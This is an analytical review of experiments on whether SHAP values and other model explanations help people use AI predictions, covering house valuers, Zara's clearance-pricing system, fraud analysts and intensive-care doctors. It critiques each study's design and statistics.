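In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP values with another kind of explanation. They recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate the prices of Dutch houses from a synthetic dataset based on real ones. A random forest predicted each price from ten features, which participants also saw. The researchers call one explanation "feature importance scores", but their methods description shows that these were SHAP values.

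The other two explanations were counterfactual, describing how the house would have to differ for the model to predict a price 50,000 lower. One gave a single value for each feature, such as a living area of 100 square metres, and the other gave a range, such as 95 to 105 square metres. A control group saw only the prediction.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four groups, with roughly 60 people in each, so comparisons between explanations are comparisons between different people. The abstract calls the design within-subjects, but that term is for experiments in which each person tries every condition. Here, each person completed three different tasks but stayed in one group.

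In the first task, participants saw a house, the prediction and their group's explanation, estimated the true price, and then learned it. They did this for 20 houses. Those with SHAP values had errors about 0.10 standard deviations smaller than the control group's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.163). Those with ranges had errors about 0.16 standard deviations smaller, a significant difference at the 5% level. Single counterfactual values came in between (p = 0.079).

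Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so their data don't support their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the others. The result for SHAP values is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 0.23 standard deviations to a small harm of 0.04, which includes the benefit they found for ranges.

In the second task, participants priced 20 more houses without help and guessed what the AI would predict. The groups did equally well at both, so the ranges had not taught people how the model worked.

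The third task measured reliance. For each of 30 houses, participants decided whether the AI's price or their own should count, without first seeing the AI's price. When all ten features were visible, the group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, while the group with SHAP values did not. Ranges multiplied a person's odds of choosing the AI by an estimated factor of more than 50. An estimate this large usually means that many participants chose the AI nearly always or nearly never. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, every group chose the AI in most cases and the differences between groups disappeared.

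Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI. Ranges may therefore have helped in the first task because participants followed the AI more, rather than because they judged individual predictions better. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations because participants gave no estimate before seeing the prediction.

They also describe the target for the counterfactuals inconsistently, first as 50,000 below the house's true value and in the next sentence as 50,000 below the predicted value. If they used the true value, the counterfactuals contained a faint clue to the right answer that the SHAP values did not. The clue would have been hard to use, but it would make the comparison with SHAP unfair.

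Motivation may have been low in all groups. Participants worked through 70 houses in about 25 minutes for £1.50 and a chance of winning a £50 gift card, so those shown ten SHAP values per house may not have read many of them.

### Why SHAP values had little to add

There is a theoretical reason to expect small effects in both experiments. Software calculates SHAP values from the features and the model, so they add no information about the house. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal user who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from this kind of explanation. An ideal user with all the model's inputs does not need the prediction either, because they could work out an equally good estimate themselves.

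Real people are not ideal users, and the Ames participants gained a great deal from predictions. The proof is still useful because it shows that an explanation can help only by helping people make better use of information they already have. If all of that information is also in the model, adopting the model's price will often work just as well.

The case for explanations is stronger when the user has information that the model lacks. Suppose a model predicts 400,000 euros for a flat from older records, but a valuer knows that the owners have just renovated it. The predicted price alone doesn't show whether the valuer should adjust for the renovation, but the SHAP value for condition can help. If it is −30,000, the model has treated the flat as run-down and the valuer should raise the price. If it is +20,000, the prediction probably includes the renovation already, and raising the price would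 count it twice.

If the screen says "condition: poor" for a renovated flat, the valuer can see that the record is out of date without a SHAP value. The SHAP value adds a rough indication of how much the mistake mattered. It is only rough because −30,000 is measured against the background flats, and the SHAP value for a renovated flat would presumably be positive. Feature attributions are more useful when the inputs are correct but the user can't tell how much a particular one influenced the prediction.

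### A photograph only people could see

The value of private information depends on whether people can combine it with a prediction. *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could do this with 15 houses in southern California. The model, a random forest, used the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants saw the same information, and about half of them also saw a photograph of the house. Everyone first estimated the price, then saw the model's price with a range showing its uncertainty, and then adjusted that price as well as they could. The researchers told participants that the model had not used the photographs. The table shows average errors for the 101 participants left after exclusions.

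| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Participants with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

People who saw the photographs improved on the model by a statistically significant amount, about $15,000 or 9%. Without photographs, the improvement was $3,000 and not significant. This is a rare case of laypeople improving on a price model, but with only 15 houses, the size of the benefit could easily be different in another sample.

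The photographs reduced people's errors by almost $51,000 when they worked alone but by only $12,000 when they also had the model's price. One possible reason is that the photographs partly repeated information the model had already used. For example, a photograph of a large house in an expensive street overlaps with the floor area and the address. Another possible reason is that people saw something important in the photographs but didn't adjust the price enough. The measure of complementary information could distinguish between these explanations by showing how much more accurate the price estimate could have been with the best use of both sources.

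Hemmer and colleagues suggest that feature attributions could help people check whether the model's prediction already includes something they have noticed. They showed no attributions, so this remains a hypothesis. Participants in the two SHAP experiments had no photograph or similar information. A future experiment could show photographs to half the participants, and SHAP values to half of those with photographs and half of those without. If the argument about private information is right, SHAP values should help mainly the participants who have a photograph.

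### An explanation that people needed but undervalued

The closest existing test is the second experiment of *Preference for Explainable AI*, in which participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned privately that the borrower had spent the gap in full-time professional training. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job, so the label might be wrong, depending on how much the gap had contributed to it.

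Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is the main reason for half of such labels. Borrowers whose gap was harmless repay 90% of the time when the gap is the main reason for the label, and 30% of the time when something else is. A participant who has the private information but no explanation does best by always predicting repayment, which is right 60% of the time. With an explanation, the participant can predict repayment when the gap is the main reason and default when it isn't. Those predictions are right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% overall. Before learning about the training, the same participant would have had little reason to doubt the label in either case, so the explanation is useful only in combination with the private information.

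Chan reports that the explanations did improve accuracy in this way. Yet, as the previous section described, participants would pay about a quarter less for an explanation once they had the private information, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough.

The design makes curiosity unlikely to explain the whole pattern. *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the plan registered before the experiment, called for 1,000 participants. Half would see any explanation they bought before making their final prediction, and the other half would see it afterwards. An explanation that arrives afterwards can satisfy curiosity but can't improve the prediction, so the difference between the groups shows how much people would pay for help with the prediction.

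All participants stated a price first without the private information and then with it, so some of the fall could come from being asked twice or from fading interest. But half of the participants also received a short guide that worked through the two cases, one in which the gap was the main reason for the label and one in which it was not. With this guide, the amount rose instead, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Repetition alone can't explain both the fall and the rise.

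The explanation participants could buy was a single line naming the main feature behind the label, not a table of SHAP values. It answered exactly the question raised by their private information. Chan did use SHAP in the main experiment. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) describes a plan to show some participants a SHAP interpretation of why the AI classified a borrower as risky. That experiment was about fairness and did not give participants private facts to combine with the explanation.

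A SHAP table for a house can contain the same kind of answer, but the user has to find the relevant line among ten or more and recognise why it matters. Correlated features make this harder. If the data include both a busy road and a low neighbourhood rating, SHAP may divide the effect of traffic noise between them, and a valuer who knows that the flat is quiet would see only part of that effect next to "road".

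The guide in Chan's experiment suggests a simple remedy. Software could ask valuers what they know about a property that is missing from the records, then show the relevant SHAP values with a note on what to do if the prediction already reflects that information and what to do if it doesn't. Requiring people to click a button to see the explanation is riskier, because those with the most useful private knowledge may be the least inclined to click.

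## Property valuers and retail managers working with price models

Working valuers, unlike the online participants who priced houses in Ames, often know things about a property and its market that are missing from a model's data. In a small experiment in Vienna, valuers improved on a model's prices.

### Thirteen experts in Vienna

Kmen, Navratil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis*, trained an XGBoost model on 21,736 apartment sales in Vienna from 2018 to 2022. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They asked 13 real estate experts to value newly built apartments that had sold in 2023. The experts worked with limited information, with their profession's usual methods, and with the model.

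Kmen and colleagues report that the model was about as accurate as the experts and needed much less time. The experts were most accurate when they worked with the model. The time saving is for the model on its own, because an expert who does all the usual work and then consults a model saves no time.

Only one of the three conditions included the model, so the study can't separate the effect of the model's predictions from the effect of any explanation. The improvement may not need an explanation, because combining two estimates can itself reduce the error. If the expert and the model both have typical errors of 40,000 euros, correlated at 0.5, the plain average of their prices has a typical error of about 34,600 euros. Experts working with the model would have to beat this average to show that collaboration adds something. *Dataset Evaluating Human–Machine Collaboration through a Comparative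 Analysis* (2025) contains the experts' valuations, the model's predictions and the sale prices, so anyone could check whether they do.

The dataset's description also dates the expert interviews to 2024, so the experts could have known how the market moved during 2023, while the model's training data ended in 2022. That knowledge usefully complements the model's predictions, but it would add less at a company that retrains its model every month. On the other hand, a study of new apartments probably underestimates what valuers can contribute, because new apartments rarely have problems that the records miss, such as damp cellars or worn-out kitchens.

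Thirteen experts are too few to settle much. If each expert worked in every condition, at least 11 of the 13 would have to be more accurate with the model than with their usual methods for a simple count to be statistically significant at p < 0.05. Eleven would give p = 0.02, and 10 would give p = 0.09. A study this small could also miss a sizeable difference in accuracy between the experts and the model, so "about as accurate" does not mean "equally accurate".

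The order of the conditions could also affect the results. If the experts worked first with limited information, then with their usual methods and then with the model, practice alone could have made the last condition look best. Researchers can guard against this by varying the order, but three conditions have six possible orders, which leaves two or three experts for each.

### What valuers want from an explanation

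SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, whereas valuers usually start from similar homes that sold recently, called comparables, and adjust each sale price for differences from the home being valued. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed an explanation that follows the valuers' approach and discussed it with four valuers and a business analyst who works with valuers.

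All five professionals were willing to try AI, and one said they would not trust a prediction without an explanation. Another considered adjusted comparables ideal, because they match professional practice and make the reasoning quick to check. The professionals liked explanations that changed one feature at a time, and they took a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable was a poor match. Some simply wanted AI to find them more comparables.

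However, valuers can be familiar with price adjustments without understanding them. One valuer said of the standard adjustments used at work, "we only use them, not derive them". Valuers might likewise accept an AI's adjustments without asking where they came from.

In the interviews, the valuers saw a version without an explanation and several versions of adjusted comparables, but no list of feature contributions. The interviews therefore do not show that valuers prefer adjusted comparables to SHAP values, the main alternative, although they had good reasons to like the format.

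In an earlier round, Zhang and colleagues watched 25 students use several displays, including one that showed a regression weight for each feature. Some students without a technical background found the weights abstract and preferred concrete examples. The one participant with valuation experience thought the weights were reasonable because they matched the participant's existing knowledge. Similarly, confident German experts relied more on SHAP values that matched their beliefs.

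### Reading the adjustments

The paper's example screen shows a 106-year-old house with 910 square feet of living area in King County, the area around Seattle. The software takes the known sale prices of two comparable houses and adjusts each price for the features that differ. Amounts are rounded and in thousands of dollars.

| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 600.0 | 710.0 |
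| Bathrooms | 0 | +3.1 |
| Living area | −76.8 | −98.7 |
| Condition | +2.8 | 0 |
| Distance to the centre | +44.8 | +47.9 |
| Adjusted price | 570.7 | 662.3 |
| Weight, based on similarity | 46% | 54% |

The screen presents the weighted average of the adjusted prices, $620,200, as the estimated value. A valuer can question every line. For example, the first comparable is only about 80 metres farther from the centre than the house, yet the adjustment for distance is $44,800, which few valuers would accept. A SHAP value of +$150,000 for a central location might look plausible while hiding the same jump in price over a short distance.

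The method calculates adjustments by moving from the comparable to the house in steps, through imaginary houses in between, and tracking how the model's prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues call this a trace. It can follow a curved relationship, which a single fixed amount per square foot can't. To find the steps, the software minimises

$$L=\lambda_F L_F+\lambda_S L_S+\lambda_D L_D+\lambda_M L_M+\lambda_E L_E$$

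$L_F$ is the gap between the trace and the model's predictions. The other terms penalise changing many features in one step, changing the same feature repeatedly, reversing direction and taking uneven steps. The $\lambda$ values set how much each penalty counts. A simpler trace is easier to read but follows the model less closely.

The example shows this compromise. The model predicts $504,600 for the house, about $116,000 less than the estimate on the same screen. Roughly $64,000 of this gap arises because the adjustments start from the comparables' real sale prices, which were higher than the model's predictions for them. This is a sensible correction that SHAP lacks. The remaining $51,000 or so arises because the adjustments are smaller than the differences between the model's own predictions. For the second comparable, the model predicts $125,400 more than for the house, but the adjustments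 total only $47,700. The adjustments therefore only partly explain how the model priced the house.

One of the valuers raised a related objection. The imaginary houses have no market prices, so basing one adjustment on another could add uncertainty.

SHAP could produce a similar table without this gap. If the software uses a single comparable as the background data, the SHAP values add up exactly to the difference between the model's predictions for the two homes, and any feature that is the same in both homes gets a value of zero. A valuer could add these values to the comparable's sale price as adjustments. Neither the interviews nor the experiment below tested this version.

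### Adjusted comparables in an experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 330 people from Prolific, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each participant saw one of four displays, with between one and four comparables per case:

- The plain display showed the comparables and their average, weighted by similarity.
- The regression display added a weight for each feature, from a linear regression fitted to the comparables.
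- The linear display adjusted each comparable with LIME.
- The trace display adjusted each comparable step by step.

Participants entered a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the researchers took its midpoint as the estimate. People with the trace display made significantly smaller errors than people with the other displays (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The regression and linear displays were no better than the plain one.

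The two displays closest to feature attributions did not help, but they are poor substitutes for SHAP values. A regression on at most four houses cannot determine separate weights for six features. The linear display used LIME, which describes the model near the comparable, and extended that description to the house, where it might not hold.

Participants may also have done best with the trace display because its estimates were more accurate. Each display showed its own estimated value, and the trace produced the most accurate ones in the researchers' tests without participants. Someone who simply copied the number on the screen would therefore have done best with the trace. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a better estimate. Showing everyone the trace's estimate, with or without the steps behind it, would do so.

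Participants gave the displays similar ratings for helpfulness and ease of use. They tended to rate the detailed steps lower than the other parts, but the difference was not significant. In the student round, one participant stopped opening the steps after a few cases had convinced him. People may have relied on the adjusted prices more than on the reasoning behind them.

### Predicted and recommended prices

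The valuers in these studies worked with predicted prices. A predicted price is an estimate of what a home will sell for, and the sale eventually shows how far off it was. Shops more often use recommended prices, which tell a manager what to charge to reach a goal. If the goal is revenue and all sales take place in one week, the recommended price is

$$p^*=\arg\max_p\;\; p\cdot\min\{q(p),\,\text{stock}\}$$

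where $q(p)$ is the number of customers the system expects to buy at price $p$. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left in the last week of a sale. The system expects to sell 60 at 50 euros, for 3,000 euros, or 95 at 30 euros, for 2,850 euros. If leftover coats are worthless, it recommends 50 euros, even though 40 coats will remain unsold.

A manager may reject this advice because they think the forecast is wrong. For example, they may expect a cold week in which 80 people would pay 50 euros. SHAP values for the demand forecast could help here by showing whether the weather affected the forecast. They would help little if the manager accepts the forecast but has a different goal, such as emptying the stockroom.

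Recommended prices are also harder to judge afterwards. If a manager charges 30 euros for a coat, nobody learns how many would have sold at 50. Researchers can record whether managers follow the advice, but to find out whether following it makes more money, they need to compare similar shops or products priced in different ways.

Predicting a price and recommending one can be hard to tell apart in property. A mortgage valuation is a prediction, while an agent who advises an owner on an asking price is making a recommendation, and the right figure depends on how long the owner is willing to wait. The German experts were predicting asking prices, so they had to guess what other sellers had decided to charge.

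### How often Zara's managers followed the system

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied recommended prices at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Zara holds a 10-to-12-week clearance sale at the end of each season. Every week, one manager per country decides which groups of products to mark down further, and by how much. Prices can only fall, and once two groups have the same price, they must keep matching prices for the rest of the sale.

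Managers used to rely on a rule of thumb. They divided the remaining stock by current weekly sales to estimate when it would run out, and cut the price if that date fell after the end of the sale. They also liked to merge price groups, which left them with fewer decisions.

In 2008, Zara tested a system that forecasts demand and calculates the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the rest of a clearance sale. In a pilot in two countries, clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the system in other countries but left the final decision to managers. Each week, they saw a recommended price and a revenue forecast for every price group. If they entered a different price, the system recalculated the forecast, so they could see how the change would affect revenue. This is arguably more useful for a pricing decision than a list of the factors behind the recommendation.

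Zara expected managers to follow the advice, since their pay rose with revenue. The table shows what they did in the winter 2010 sale, in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores and the 22 where a franchise partner owned them.

| Manager's decision | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Charged the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Charged less | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Charged more | 16.4% | 15.1% |

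Managers often cut prices when the system recommended no change. The median markdown was zero in the recommendations and about 20% in the managers' decisions.

These rates don't measure how much the system changed managers' minds. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that a manager may already have had the recommended price in mind. When the recommendation was to keep last week's price, a manager who did nothing also counted as following it. Telling agreement from persuasion would require an estimate from each manager before they saw the recommendation, as weight of advice does.

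Managers were more likely to overrule the system when stock was selling slowly. In own-store countries, they set a price different from the system's 39% of the time on average, and the probability rose by 0.9 percentage points for each additional week a product group's stock was expected to last. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still following their old rule, partly because stock and sales figures were prominent on the screen and revenue was not.

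That is a reasonable reading, but slow sales could also mean the forecast was too optimistic. A manager who knew customers disliked a coat would then be right to cut its price. The study does not estimate how much revenue each departure gained or lost, so it doesn't show which were mistakes. The pilot suggests only that the system was better than the old method on average.

Workload had opposite effects in the two kinds of country, so a company can't assume that busy staff will rely on its model. With one more price group to manage, own-store managers were 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the advice, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely, though the franchise result is statistically weaker. Own-store managers may have simplified the task by merging groups, and franchise managers by leaving more of it to the system.

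### Two changes to the screen

In summer 2011, Zara added a measure of revenue to the screen. It showed clearance revenue so far as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. Managers could now see how well they were doing on the goal that determined their pay. In summer 2012, Zara added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year for comparison.

The revenue measure alone had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the system's recommendations. After Zara added the previous year's figure, the share they followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores. Managers apparently needed a reference point to make sense of the measure.

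Zara made both changes everywhere at once, which left no group of managers without them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used countries where Zara runs its own stores for comparison, although managers there saw the same screens and had helped to design them. According to UCLA Anderson Review, these managers had begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared in the system. The comparison understates the effect of the changes if the new screens also made these managers follow more recommendations, and overstates it if franchise managers were catching up for some other reason, such as pressure from headquarters.

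The researchers argue that the changes did more than remind managers to use the system, because a reminder should also have worked in 2011. This argument is not conclusive, because a comparison with their own past results is harder for managers to ignore than an unexplained score and could have drawn their attention to the whole system.

The largest increase, 15.3 points, was among the quarter of franchise managers who had previously followed the fewest recommendations. Among the quarter who had followed the most, the share fell by 4.7 points. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca emphasise the gain among reluctant managers. But some of this pattern would appear even without a change to the screen, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

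The evidence on revenue is weaker still. Zara's revenue measure was generally higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, and managers also followed more recommendations. But fashions, the economy and the managers' experience changed over those three years, which could also explain the rise. Zara disguised the revenue figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The 5.8% from the pilot measures the effect of introducing the system in two countries, not the effect of the new screens.

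Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of recommendations on average. Neither change explained how the system arrived at a price. Zara could have tested such an explanation by showing it alongside the revenue figures in a random half of countries, then comparing adherence and revenue between the two halves.

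## Fraud analysts and doctors shown SHAP values

Zara's managers saw a revenue forecast beside each recommended price, but no explanation of how the system had arrived at it. In two experiments, researchers gave that kind of explanation to fraud analysts who review card payments for an online retailer. The analysts did not set prices, but they were professionals doing their usual task with a model the retailer already used, and the researchers knew which payments had turned out to be fraudulent.

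### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

The retailer's model gives each payment a risk score. Software approves payments with a low score, declines those with a high one and sends the uncertain ones to an analyst. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three experienced analysts to approve or decline 1,300 of these uncertain payments.

The analysts first saw only the details of the payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. Next they also saw the score. In the last stage they saw the score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, showing those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

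| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

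The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 points less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10). Adding SHAP values seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy with almost no extra time, but no explanation was significantly better than the score alone. For SHAP, the raw figures give a p-value of about 0.06 before correcting for the number of comparisons, so this is weak evidence at best that SHAP helped.

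Part of the drop in accuracy with the score came from the mix of payments. The researchers aimed for half the payments in every arm to be fraudulent, but the published rates imply that 46% were fraudulent in the data-only arm and 53% in the arm with the score. The analysts approved about three quarters of all payments, so they were bound to make more mistakes where there was more fraud. If exactly half the payments in each arm had been fraudulent, they would have been right about 60% of the time with data only, 53% with the score and 60% with SHAP. The score would then have lowered accuracy by 7 points instead of 11, and SHAP would only have restored it to the level without a model.

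Even 60% accuracy is poor for professionals, since tossing a coin would give 50%. But the researchers had set up the test so that half the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the real queue. Analysts who expect the usual rate will approve too many payments in such a test.

### The same analysts with a realistic queue

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using payments they had not seen. This time each arm had 500 payments, and 15% of them were fraudulent. The analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new arms had sham explanations. One listed random features from the model, and the other listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in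 the time of the payment.

The researchers also changed the definition of a good decision. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but the retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from a declined customer, and more from a large payment than from a small one. They therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost:

$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{\sum_{\text{declined legitimate}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{missed fraud}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

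Here $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$. The researchers assumed that a customer's later purchases are worth three times the current one ($\lambda=3$). A declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase ($\beta=0.5$) and a 10% chance of never coming back ($\delta=0.1$). A missed fraud costs three times the payment ($\alpha=3$), partly because it attracts more fraud. Declining a legitimate payment of 100 dollars therefore costs 80 dollars, while approving a fraudulent one costs 300. With these weights, an analyst should decline any payment with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent.

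| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
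| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. But if fraudulent and legitimate payments are of similar size, the retailer would lose about 13% of its possible revenue, more than in any arm. Accuracy would therefore have been a misleading measure of the analysts' performance.

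The score now made the analysts faster and more accurate (p = 0.03). It did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because the analysts mainly declined fewer legitimate payments, which is the less expensive kind of mistake. None of the explanations improved decisions beyond the score alone. SHAP made the analysts 16 seconds slower than the score alone (p = 0.01), and they did about as well with random features as with SHAP values.

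### What the redesign overturned

Amarasinghe and colleagues say that their design led to drastically different conclusions from those of the first experiment. The results for the score did differ sharply, since it reduced accuracy in the first experiment and increased it in the second. The results for the explanations differed less. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that explanations significantly improved accuracy in the first experiment, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that this gain was not significant. Neither experiment gives good evidence that SHAP values improved the analysts' decisions.

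The artificial mix of payments also can't explain the reversal on its own. If the first experiment's queue had contained 15% fraud, and the analysts had still caught fraud and declined legitimate payments at the same rates, they would have been right 77% of the time with data only, 72% with the score and 79% with SHAP. The data-only and SHAP figures are close to those in the second experiment, but the score figure is ten points lower. This comparison is rough, because the second experiment counts escalated payments as correct and analysts may behave differently when fraud is common. The score arm of the first experiment had only 200 payments, and its low result may have been partly bad luck, in which case the apparent recovery with SHAP was partly a return to normal.

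The researchers added ten minutes for every escalated payment, to allow for the senior colleague's work. If the averages in the table include this penalty, as the method implies, it accounts for 35 of the 79 seconds in the data-only arm and 13 of the 51 seconds with the score. The analysts' own time per payment would then be about 44 seconds with data only, 38 with the score, 48 with SHAP and 49 with random features. The score mostly saved the senior colleague's time. Explanations added about ten seconds of reading for the analysts, whether they used SHAP or random features.

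The study's design may have put SHAP at a disadvantage. The arms ran one after another, and SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, so they may have learned to skip such lists by the time they reached the sham explanations. Unlike at work, they received no feedback, so they had little chance to find out when an explanation was worth reading. In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported double-checking the explanations, while another stopped using them when they made no sense. The retailer's online fraud team had only three analysts to recruit, so one person's habits could shift the result of a whole arm.

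The researchers explain the result by saying that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so it saves them time but gives them no new information. The participants who priced houses in Ames were in a similar position because they had little usable information that the model lacked.

### Doctors choosing a dose

Medical studies have included larger groups of professionals. An early and much-cited test of SHAP asked five anaesthetists to predict which patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. They did better when they saw a model's predictions with SHAP explanations than when they saw no predictions. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the benefit may have come entirely from the predictions.

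*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice with and without an explanation. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 written cases of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor entered doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the doses recommended by an AI, or the AI's doses with a simple chart of the features that mattered most. The chart was a feature-importance display of the same general kind as SHAP.

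The table shows how far doses differed from those that doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice.

| Advice | Difference in fluid dose | Difference in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.04 µg per kg per minute |
| AI's doses | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 µg per kg per minute |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 µg per kg per minute |

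The AI's advice significantly changed both doses, with or without an explanation. The explanation had no measurable further effect on the doses, and doctors took about the same time in every arm.

These figures are less informative than weight of advice. They count differences in either direction, so some of the movement is ordinary disagreement between doctors. They also don't account for how far the advice was from the dose a doctor would have chosen alone, which matters most for the comparison with colleagues. The other doctors' doses were real prescriptions and may have been close to what the participants would have chosen anyway, so the smaller shift does not show that doctors trust an AI more than their peers.

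The experiment also cannot show whether the AI improved treatment, because doctors disagree widely about how much fluid to give in sepsis and the cases had no agreed correct dose.

### Doctors estimating a probability

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) measured weight of advice in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. Their 32 doctors at the Medical University of Vienna estimated the chance that each of 59 critically ill patients would survive if admitted to intensive care, then saw an AI's estimate and revised their own. This is close to what a valuer does with a predicted price.

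The researchers told the doctors that two AI systems were available and that one of them explained its estimates. Both systems actually gave the same estimate for a given patient, and the researchers randomized whether a doctor saw it with an explanation. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one (p = 0.115).

The overall median weight of 0.33 combines two different responses. In 30% of cases, the doctors did not change their estimate at all. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, so doctors who responded to the advice tended to move about halfway towards it. A company that looked only at the overall median might wrongly conclude that all its staff were moving a third of the way.

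However, the chart in this experiment listed both real and fictional factors, and the researchers had generated the importance values at random. This made it closer to the sham explanations shown to the fraud analysts than to SHAP values. Some doctors questioned the factors, which may have made them more sceptical of the advice. Merely adding a chart did not make the doctors follow the AI more, but an accurate explanation might have had a different effect. The researchers did not report whether the revised estimates were closer to the truth.

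### Liking an explanation and using it

Several months after the Vienna experiment, Laxar and colleagues asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without (p = 0.007). Both systems had given the same advice, and the doctors had followed it to about the same extent.

Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe doses closer to the AI's advice when it came with an explanation. Most doctors rated the explanations poorly, with an average of about 2 out of 5, and some commented that the features in the chart made no physiological sense.

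Ratings might fail to predict adherence because a doctor can read an explanation closely and use it to reject the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tested this possibility by recording where doctors looked. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not spend more time looking at them. Doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the accompanying explanations, even though these might have helped most when the advice was unsafe.

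The fraud analysts' confidence also rose, but their work did not improve. They said they were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. The retailer also lost the most revenue in the LIME arm, though not significantly more than in the others. The sham explanations lowered the analysts' confidence and led them to rate the information on the screen much lower, even though it still included the payment details and the score. The analysts could evidently tell that the explanations were nonsense, and they decided about as well as before.

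Some medical studies of SHAP rely on opinions alone. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals, who largely preferred a SHAP chart to two other kinds of explanation because it was easy to understand. The participants judged one standard case and made no treatment decisions.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four patients, and showed a SHAP chart beside the AI's recommendation for one of them. According to Haas and colleagues, the clinicians found the AI more useful with the chart. But every clinician saw the displays in the same order, starting with no AI, then plain advice, then SHAP, so some of the increase may come from getting used to the system. The AI also sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each group,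 and the SHAP values showed only why a patient belonged to a group, not why the AI recommended that group's treatment.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations had no significant effect on clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

The Vienna doctors knew roughly how much they relied on the AI. Those who said at the end of the session that the software had influenced them more tended to have moved further towards its advice (a correlation of 0.81), as did those who trusted the software more in general (0.56). But it wasn't clear from their ratings how little the explanation had changed their reliance.

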